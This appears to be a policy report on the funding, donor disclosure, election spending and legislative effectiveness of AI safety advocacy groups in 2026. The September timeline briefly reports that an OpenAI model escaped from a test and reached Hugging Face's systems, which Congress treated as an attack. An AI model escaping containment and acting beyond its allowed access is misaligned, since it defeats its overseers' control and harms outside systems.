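Canada's Parliament approved a foreign influence registry in June 2024. The planned registry will cover people who try to influence Canadian political or governmental processes under arrangements with foreign states or entities connected to them. A private British non-profit that sends an employee to Ottawa would not have to join this registry unless a foreign state was involved, but it would still have to follow Canada's ordinary lobbying law.

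| Scheme | Does it cover private foreign organisations? | What usually decides an advocacy group's case |
|---|---|---|
| United States, FARA | Yes | Whether someone acts at the organisation's request, and whether an LDA registration covers the work |
| Britain | No, unless a foreign power is behind the arrangement | Whether a foreign power directs the work |
| Australia | Only those with government ties or primarily political objectives | Whether the foreign organisation exists mainly for political ends |
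| Canada, planned | No, unless connected to a foreign state | Whether a foreign state or related entity is party to the arrangement |

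## Who pays for the advocacy, and must the donors be named?

A few wealthy donors have paid for much of the advocacy described so far. In 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies the groups want to regulate, also became a major donor, and employees of several AI companies gave money for election campaigns. American law lets charities and 501(c)(4)s keep most donors' names private. But some donors publish their grants and others appear in election filings, so outsiders can trace part of the money.

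### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes a database of its grants. It gave the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023, in addition to supporting Horizon's fellows. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, writes that the foundation has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he says he has since moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle.

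Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes the recipients and amounts. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He has funded groups that want to restrain AI companies, but he has also invested in one, leading Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

FLI depends less on yearly donations than most groups do. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, according to FLI's tax return. With an endowment that large, FLI doesn't have to please any current donor, and it makes grants to other organisations.

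AI company employees have paid mostly for election work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and five of its employees gave more than $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Amodei gave $1 million of this, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Curi also names donors from OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory.

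### Do the groups serve Anthropic?

Critics say the groups serve Anthropic or effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and it has many followers in AI safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would suit it. According to Curi, Trump's allies renewed the attack on Anthropic and its allies in September 2026.

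The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants tighter campaign finance laws, counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The total includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. On this view, Anthropic is also trying to shape the rules for its own industry, even though it asks for stricter ones.

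The charge is most plausible for Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) that Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's priorities as more public visibility into AI companies, no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard, export controls on chips, and regulation of the most serious risks. In its own statement, Anthropic (2026) asks for transparency, independent evaluations, tighter export controls, and government power to block dangerous models.

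These agendas are very similar, but that doesn't prove Anthropic dictated the group's agenda. Companies usually fund groups that already agree with them, and Carson was campaigning for similar rules at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) before Anthropic funded Public First Action. The rules would also bind Anthropic. But it might find them easier to follow than smaller rivals would, and export controls would slow its Chinese competitors.

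Other groups can point to cases where they opposed Anthropic:

- In 2024 the CAIS Action Fund and Encode sponsored California's SB 1047 in a form that Anthropic declined to support.
- In 2025 Encode worked for New York's RAISE Act while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly worried that the bill was too broad.
- In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI joined the lawsuit against Anthropic and four other AI companies.
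- ControlAI and PauseAI want governments to stop the kind of development on which Anthropic's business depends.

The two disputes over state bills were partly about how far the bills should go, since Anthropic later accepted an amended SB 1047. The lawsuit and the campaigns for a ban are much stronger evidence against the idea that these groups work for Anthropic.

The claim that the groups belong to one movement is harder to dismiss, because several share funders, and many of their staff and donors know each other through effective altruism. Sharing funders is not improper, since environmental and civil liberties groups also have large donors in common. But a legislator who hears the same request from three groups with the same funder should not assume that three separate constituencies want it.

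### What each kind of organisation must reveal

A charity files a yearly tax return that anyone can read. It lists the charity's total income, senior staff pay and grants to other organisations. Most charities must also tell the IRS who their large donors are, usually those who gave $5,000 or more, but the public copy leaves out the names. A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one person or family, must publish its large donors and its grants, so the public can find its gifts to a charity in the foundation's own return.

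A 501(c)(4) files a similar return, and since 2020 it has not even had to give the IRS its donors' names. If Public First Action uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due in May 2027, and it can get an extension until November 2027, a year after the midterms. The return will show how much it raised and which organisations it funded, but not who gave the money.

A super PAC must publicly name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, along with their employer and occupation, but voters may have to wait for the names. Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, reported no donations up to 30 September 2026. It then spent $400,000 on the South Carolina Senate race, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Voters could not yet see where that money came from.

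### How unnamed money reaches a super PAC

Suppose a donor wants to help elect candidates who favour AI safeguards, but doesn't want to be named:

1. The donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) without instructions on how to spend it.
2. The 501(c)(4) spends $600,000 on policy work and gives $400,000 to a super PAC.
3. The super PAC names the 501(c)(4) as its donor in a report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law.
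4. The super PAC buys advertisements. A voter who looks it up finds the name of the non-profit, but no public record names the original donor.

A 501(c)(4) can legally do election work as long as that isn't its main activity and none of the election money comes from foreign donors. The IRS has never set a percentage limit on election work, but many lawyers advise keeping it below half of spending. Outsiders can hardly check for foreign money if the group doesn't name its donors.

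Federal law also forbids making a political contribution in someone else's name. If the donor had told the 501(c)(4) to pass on the $400,000, the group would have acted as a conduit. In 2017 the FEC fined the American Conservative Union $350,000 over a $1.7 million donation it had transferred from an anonymous donor to a super PAC, according to an editorial in The Washington Times (2023). Whether a gift is legal can therefore depend on a private conversation that investigators can rarely reconstruct.

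### Public First Action's money

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million and said the group could not use the money to influence federal elections. By April Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Since that money could not have come from Anthropic, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that it came from other donors, whom the group refused to name.

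Six people had given directly to the super PACs, so their names were public. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard".

On 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had not given again by then, but it gave another $20 million on 21 July. That brings the reported total to at least $100 million, of which Anthropic gave $40 million. The other named gifts that journalists have reported add up to a few million, so donors who have not been publicly named probably gave more than half of the total.

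Much more of this money has reached super PACs since April. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites FEC filings showing that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. The total, $24.3 million, is more than four times the April figure. Public First PAC then sent $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values, so adding up the receipts of all three super PACs would count that $4.3 million twice.

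Anthropic says neither of its gifts can be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office. If Public First Action has followed this condition, Anthropic paid for none of the $24.3 million. But the gifts could still have helped the group spend more on elections. If it would have run the same policy programme without them, Anthropic's $40 million freed other donors' money for campaigns. Spending on policy also makes it easier for a 501(c)(4) to show that elections are not its main activity. About a quarter of what Public First Action has raised has gone to the super PACs, well below the usual limit of half.

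Anthropic's money can also pay for issue advertisements, which discuss a political subject without telling people how to vote (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports*, 2026). In July Public First Action started a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). Such a project could change how Republican voters see AI just before an election without asking them to support a candidate. The group has not published accounts that would let outsiders check what Anthropic's gifts paid for.

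### What the two sides spent in 2026

Companies spend far more than safety groups on lobbying Congress, but in the midterm campaign the side that favours regulation spent more. Published totals differ because they count different things:

- Curi reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. This includes gifts from researchers as well as the groups' spending.
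- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in the primaries from Public First and its main opponent, Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by technology investors.
- Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million up to 6 November, with $44.4 million from the side that favours regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side.
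- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Gage's figures are the best for comparing the sides, because they apply one method to both and include the general election. They could still change, since the super PACs' full post-election reports were not due until 3 December. They also depend on which groups are counted on the safety side. Gage separates groups that fear catastrophe from "AI Populists", who object mainly to the industry's power over the technology, but the $44.4 million includes both.

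Gage calls Guardrails Alliance a populist group, although Curi describes it as a safety group. By October, it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Its supporters include AI workers and two teachers' unions. All five candidates it opposed in the general election lost, but four were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

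Some of the group's methods resemble those of its opponents. Its affiliate, Guardrails Action, warned candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The investor Jacob Eliosoff told Curi that he started giving to candidates because he feared a rich industry group would intimidate politicians into silence. A candidate who doubts the case for AI regulation could feel the same pressure from Guardrails.

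Public First worked mostly by supporting candidates in both parties. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, according to Gage. Those results also fit the national swing. In October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener won a seat in Congress.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in which Assembly member Alex Bores ran. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him because of his work on the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. The Bloomberg report's total for both sides, more than $29 million, probably includes spending by allied groups.

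Bores lost to Micah Lasher, which was a poor return for Public First's money but hardly a victory for opponents of regulation. Hashim and Irwin point out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, reports that Bores said the spending against him had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

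Super PACs must act independently of candidates. Transformer reported that Dream NYC, one of the safety-side super PACs backing Bores, had such close ties to his campaign that a government accountability group saw a risk of illegal coordination. This concern was not a finding that either had broken the law.

### Leading the Future names its donors but not its suppliers

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it names its donors in its filings. Gage lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. These gifts total $75 million, which fits reasonably well with the $52 million that Koltai says the super PAC had paid out and the roughly $20 million that Stan says remained. Koltai and the Campaign Legal Center put the money raised at $125 million or more, a figure that may include pledges the donors never paid.

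OpenAI's employees could object to the Brockmans' money because it was public. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt, according to Curi. An employee of a company that gave anonymously to Public First Action could not have protested in the same way.

Leading the Future is not fully open either. It funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't name its other donors, though Transformer notes that Build American AI is not the network's main tool for influencing elections. Leading the Future also received $100,000 from Perplex AI, a legally separate affiliate of the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity is a government contractor, so it is barred from paying for election campaigns itself.

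Its bigger problem is secrecy about where the money goes. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that the watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC on 5 May against two super PACs in the network. Think Big, which backs Democrats, had paid 96.8 per cent of its spending, more than $6.4 million, to a new company, Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission, which backs Republicans, had paid 94.4 per cent, more than $4.1 million, to another new company, Summit Ridge Media Group. These figures come from Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*.

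Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, Bot Mutiny reports. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies must have subcontracted the work to established firms, which the super PACs should have named. The complaint, which the FEC has not yet decided, would fail if the new companies produced the advertisements themselves.

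| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of election money | Donors named in its filings | Public First Action, which doesn't name its donors |
| Largest publicly known funders | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic, for policy work only; Amodei and other individuals, for elections |
| Affiliated 501(c)(4) | Build American AI, whose other donors are private | Public First Action |
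| Main disclosure complaint | New companies may hide who does the campaign work | The non-profit hides who pays for the campaigns |

A donor's name is usually more useful than an advertising firm's name to a voter deciding whom to trust. Leading the Future discloses more about who its donors are than Public First does, even though Public First Action lists transparency among its main demands of AI companies. Public First has broken no disclosure rule by using a 501(c)(4), while the complaint against Leading the Future's super PACs alleges that they broke the law.

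The FEC has been unable to rule on complaints like this one because it needs four commissioners to open investigations or impose fines, and it has had fewer since 1 May 2025. In March the FEC (2026) told a federal court that it couldn't authorise its lawyers to defend a case. NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* reported 195 pending enforcement matters. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reported that the commission will probably dismiss dozens of them.

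On 1 December, a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance two nominees who would restore the FEC's quorum (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate planned to vote on 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). New commissioners would still have to work through the backlog.

### The case for naming donors

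Voters can judge a message better if they know who paid for it. This matters especially for groups that spend money to influence AI policy, because their advertisements often don't mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience. Voters could not tell from these advertisements that the sponsor cared about AI, let alone which rules it wanted.

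Naming donors also helps the public watch for corruption. If a super PAC spends $5 million to help elect a senator who then drops an audit requirement, people should be able to find out whether an AI company's investors provided the money. The same applies if a senator adds a requirement that suits a donor to the safety side.

The Supreme Court has generally accepted these arguments in cases about election spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it allowed companies to spend without limit on elections, but eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring those who pay for political advertisements to identify themselves and some of their donors. The court had also upheld a law requiring lobbyists to report who paid them, in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). Congress could therefore probably require more disclosure from 501(c)(4)s that finance super PACs. Its members have proposed this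 since 2010 in versions of the DISCLOSE Act, but Congress has never passed one.

### The case for privacy

The main precedent for donor privacy comes from the civil rights movement. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which campaigned against racial segregation. The NAACP showed that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Alabama could not force the group to hand over the list, because people may be afraid to join an unpopular group if the state can expose them.

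The court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their large donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the donor forms online. The court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. The majority found that California collected sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used it to investigate fraud. A state that wants donors' names must have an important reason and tailor its demand to that reason.

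Neither decision gives donors a general right to fund election campaigns in secret. The NAACP proved that naming its members would put them in serious danger, and the California rule covered charities whether or not they were involved in elections. A rule limited to large gifts that pay for campaign advertisements would be more closely tied to voters' interest in knowing who is trying to persuade them.

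Donors to AI safety groups may still have real reasons for privacy. An employee of an AI company might want to support a group that is suing their employer. A donor might also fear an administration that has called warnings about AI a hoax and ordered investigations of some non-profit networks. But several employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have given under their own names.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

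In 2025 OpenAI gave its critics a practical reason to worry about privacy. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. In defending the case, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the plan, including Encode, FLI and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home.

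OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and argued that the public should know who was behind it. The question was reasonable to ask of FLI, which had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

OpenAI's subpoenas asked for much more than donors' names. Calvin said the company demanded his private messages about California's SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said it wanted a list of the journalists and congressional offices he had contacted about its plans. He also said that insurers then refused to cover his group. A group with a few employees may have to stop other work to pay a lawyer to respond to such demands, which a company with OpenAI's resources can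 answer easily. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great".

The usual case for donor disclosure supports OpenAI's question about Encode's funding, but not its request for Calvin's messages to legislators. If American law had required groups like Encode to name anyone who provided more than a tenth of their budget, as European Union rules do, OpenAI could have checked for a large gift from Musk without a subpoena. Federal courts in California can also protect private campaign communications. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), an appeals court held that supporters of a ban on same-sex marriage did not have to hand over internal messages about their campaign strategy.

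Arizona has tried to separate election money from other gifts. A law its voters approved in 2022 requires groups that spend heavily on campaign advertisements in state elections to name the original source of any gift above $5,000 that helped pay for the advertisements. A group must first notify its donors and give them 21 days to opt out of having their money used for campaigns. People at serious risk of physical harm can stay unnamed. Opponents have challenged the law in court, and it does not apply to federal elections. A similar federal rule would have revealed the large donors behind Public First Action's $24.3 million, but donors who wanted to stay private could have limited their money to its policy work.

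## Is there evidence that the advocacy changes legislation?

AI safety advocacy groups can show that legislators meet with them and sign their statements, and that some of their proposals became state law. It is much harder to show that a law passed because of them, or that they caused the surge of political interest in AI in 2026.

Advocacy can have four distinct outcomes. A group gets access when a legislator or staffer agrees to a meeting. It wins public support when a legislator signs a statement or sponsors a bill. It changes a bill's text when its wording or idea is included. The fourth outcome is an enacted law. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A legislator can listen and do nothing, or sign a statement and never mention the subject again. An MP can propose a group's amendment, and the government can reject it.

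A 2013 experiment in Congress illustrates the gap between access and support. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes the experiment, which was run with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted a bill to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to political campaigns, but it told only a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors.

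Of the offices that knew the people requesting a meeting were donors, 12.5 per cent offered one with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, against 2.4 per cent of the others. Yet the same share of each group later cosponsored the bill. Only nine members cosponsored it in total, which is too few to rule out an effect, and Congress never voted on it. Donors on both sides of the AI debate can probably expect better meetings too, but the experiment doesn't show that better meetings change how members vote.

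### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

In 2026, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, in the most detailed attempt to measure an AI safety group's results. By lgonza's count, ControlAI persuaded 125 parliamentarians to sign its statement in 16 months, or about 94 a year. About 48.5 per cent of those it briefed signed, excluding people who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting.

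Three of the other campaigns are close enough for a useful comparison:

- The People's Pledge, which began in 2011 and wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year.
- Zero Hour, which has campaigned for a climate and nature bill since 2020, won over 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years.
- The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, began in 2005 and got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion. It had about 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 allied organisations.

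lgonza concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of the nine, although it had no insider founders, famous supporters or existing public concern to build on. The conclusion about speed depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's 125 signatories include peers and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while the figures for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask cover only MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or 35 a year. That is the same rate as Zero Hour's and less than half that of the People's Pledge.

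| Campaign | Signatories per year | MPs per year | Signatories per year for each full-time parliamentary post |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | About 35 | About 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 22 to 45 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6 to 12 |

The rates in the table are lgonza's totals divided by the length and staffing of each campaign. The last column gives ranges because lgonza could only estimate how many people worked on Parliament. Zero Hour may have been more efficient than ControlAI. ControlAI's adviser counts briefings from September 2024, three months earlier than lgonza does, which makes the campaign 20 months long and lowers its rate to 75 signatories a year.

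Two members of Torchbearer Community wrote the comparison, and they declare their membership as a conflict of interest. They let ControlAI comment on their draft, and they end by recommending more funding for the group. Their figures for ControlAI come from its impact report, website and staff.

The authors also chose the comparison campaigns, all of which were well known and fairly successful. That sets a demanding standard for ControlAI's speed, but it leaves out failed campaigns, which would show how often early signatures fail to produce results. Some of the eight campaigns weren't trying to recruit parliamentarians. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors.

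The campaigns also asked for different things. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as highly demanding, because publicly calling for somewhat controversial regulation on a technical subject is a substantial commitment. But the British statement asks the government to deliver regulation that the Labour Party had already promised, so a Labour MP takes little risk by signing it. Zero Hour, by contrast, asks MPs to back a particular bill.

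Finally, the study had no control group, so nobody knows what the same parliamentarians would have done without a briefing. The authors acknowledge this problem but consider ControlAI the major cause, because they found no other country where legislators had spoken up in this way. Their reasoning is convincing for the signatures, since few people would sign a statement without being shown it, but less convincing for what MPs do afterwards. ControlAI could have tested this by choosing at random which MPs to brief first, then comparing how often they raised AI in Parliament with how often the MPs still waiting for a briefing did.

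The little evidence on what signatories do suggests that most have not spoken publicly about extinction risk. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a sceptical essay, describes a search for public remarks on AI by five MPs picked at random from ControlAI's list. One of them, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the search found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. Five is a tiny sample, but by lgonza's own count the briefings led to 20 public statements on extinction risk, so at most 20 of the 125 signatories had made one.

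ControlAI has made less legislative progress than the Big Ask had at a similar stage. The Big Ask's climate bill appeared in the government's legislative programme 18 months after the campaign began, and became law in 2008. ControlAI has been briefing parliamentarians for about two years, but the government has rejected a ban on superintelligence and postponed its own AI bill.

### What experiments with legislators have found

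Experiments can show whether advocacy changes votes, because researchers choose at random which legislators a campaign contacts. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, ran one with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners, he randomly split 120 state legislators into two groups and directed supporters' emails to only one. The emails increased support for the policy in two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online analysis of message campaigns, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from about three emails per legislator.

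Bergan and Richard Cole later tested phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. Calls from constituents raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points, and 65 calls worked no better than 22. The effect didn't depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*).

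These effects are large, but they would probably be smaller in Congress. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails stand out, while congressional offices received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. Both experiments also concerned a specific bill on a subject that wasn't very prominent, while ControlAI's standard letter is about the risk of AI in general.

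*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the result of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages. The estimate rests on many assumptions, and its plausible range is 810,000 to 17 million. ControlAI's supporters have sent about 195,000 messages, some to British politicians and not all about the same bill.

The experiment closest to ControlAI's main method, the private briefing, found no effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators face to face about bills the researchers had picked at random. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Those legislators cosponsored the bills in 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group, a difference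 that could easily be chance. In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists sent information about education funding and asked legislators to tweet their support, also with no measurable effect.

When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings on veterans' bills, legislators cosponsored the bills in 26.7 per cent of cases. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than outside advocates. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the staffer happened to have more of the popular bills. Once the researchers allowed for that, the effect fell to 4 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. But the conclusion may still be right, since an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found an effect of about 5 points.

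ControlAI tells legislators about a danger that many of them have never considered, so it may have more room to change their minds than someone briefing them on veterans' benefits. But it asks for a signature, which takes a legislator less effort than working on a bill. Camp and colleagues tested lobbying only late in the process, after legislators had largely settled the contents of the bills. They suggest that lobbying may work better earlier, when legislators are drafting and amending. That would favour groups that help write bills over groups that mainly collect supporters.

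### Why most campaigns for change fail

Few studies connect lobbying to the final fate of bills, according to *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022). One large exception is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which covers 98 issues in Washington. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, then followed each issue for about four years. To find the issues, they chose organisations at random from the federal lobbying register, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one what he or she had worked on most recently, so the sample includes obscure issues as well as famous ones.

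After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. Where it had changed, the change was usually large. Money predicted the winner poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so 47 per cent of the time. Rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, which obscured the effect of money. When one side made progress, its opponents often brought in more allies.

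If this still holds, the AI companies' larger lobbying budgets don't mean the safety groups will lose. A bigger problem is that the groups want new laws, and the side that wants change usually loses. Their clearest success in Congress was defensive. They helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and they owed that success mostly to allies with other concerns.

The study also suggests that it may be too early to judge the results of AI safety lobbying. Lobbying had gone on for at least six years on most of the 98 issues, and the oldest AI safety lobbying groups have lobbied Congress for about three. Still, the data predate super PACs, and Baumgartner and colleagues warn that existing policy may already reflect what wealthy interests won in the past. A weak link between money and policy change therefore doesn't prove that money has little influence.

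### What else explains the attention of 2026

Congress took much more interest in AI safety in the second half of 2026. The groups were lobbying hard at the time, but so much else was happening that their part is difficult to isolate:

- **July:** More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a public warning about superintelligence. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems.
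- **Early September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction.
- **8 September:** The news site Semafor reported that more than two dozen advocates, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wanted the White House to publish its voluntary safety framework.
- **9 September:** OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices asking them to act.
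- **10 September:** Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack.
- **16 September:** ARI and 19 other organisations sent Senate leaders their demands for the bill.

LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people with knowledge of the Senate talks, who said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the talks. The groups' letter came six days after news of the talks, so it can't have started them. Earlier meetings may have prepared senators to take Coxon seriously, but politicians rarely credit lobbyists for their ideas, so such an effect would be hard to detect. OpenAI and its critics also both asked for binding rules in the same fortnight, so a senator's support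 for such rules doesn't show which of them was persuasive.

Public opinion explains the timing less well. Polls for ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had found majorities for strict rules by 2025, but Congress passed no frontier AI law that year. Even if these campaigners' polls were accurate, opinion that was already favourable can't by itself explain a sudden change in the summer of 2026. It may have made legislators more willing to respond to the incidents.

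### Where the advocates came first

Some of the groups' work predates that summer. The House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, and Alex Sobel proposed the "kill switch" amendment in March. The Hugging Face incident can't have caused either. ControlAI can reasonably claim to have contributed to both, though neither changed the law.

The best evidence that advocacy influences legislation comes from California, where advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Members of Congress borrowed many of the duties it imposes when they drafted federal rules for frontier AI in June 2026. The draft appeared a month before the Hugging Face incident made such rules urgent, so advocates had already helped develop a text.

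The groups that sponsored SB 53 can say they contributed to the law, but nobody can show that California would not have passed a similar one without them. The bill also followed the advice of the governor's expert panel, Anthropic endorsed it, and leading developers had already promised to publish similar safety frameworks.

California has since gone further, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing two bills on AI audits on 9 September 2026, LaCasse reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires it to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Legislators introduced both bills in 2025, so the July incident can't have prompted them, though it may have helped them pass. Neither includes the shutdown requirement of the vetoed SB 1047.

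### Failure and backlash

The Center for AI Policy tried to persuade Congress directly to pass strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system for advanced AI. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, but Congress passed none of its model bills. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors would no longer fund it and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* later reported that it had closed for lack of funding.

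The closure shows that the center failed to convince donors, not that its lobbying failed. The center had also made mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and two members of its founding team left early. But donors had little evidence for judging its lobbying, because a count of meetings doesn't show whether anyone changed a bill as a result. A group that collects public signatures has something more visible to show its funders, even if the signatures do no more to get a law passed.

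Legislative success can also provoke opposition. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat its author, Alex Bores. This fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found, since opponents have more reason to spend when a campaign looks likely to win. Other legislators may now be more reluctant to sponsor a strict AI bill.

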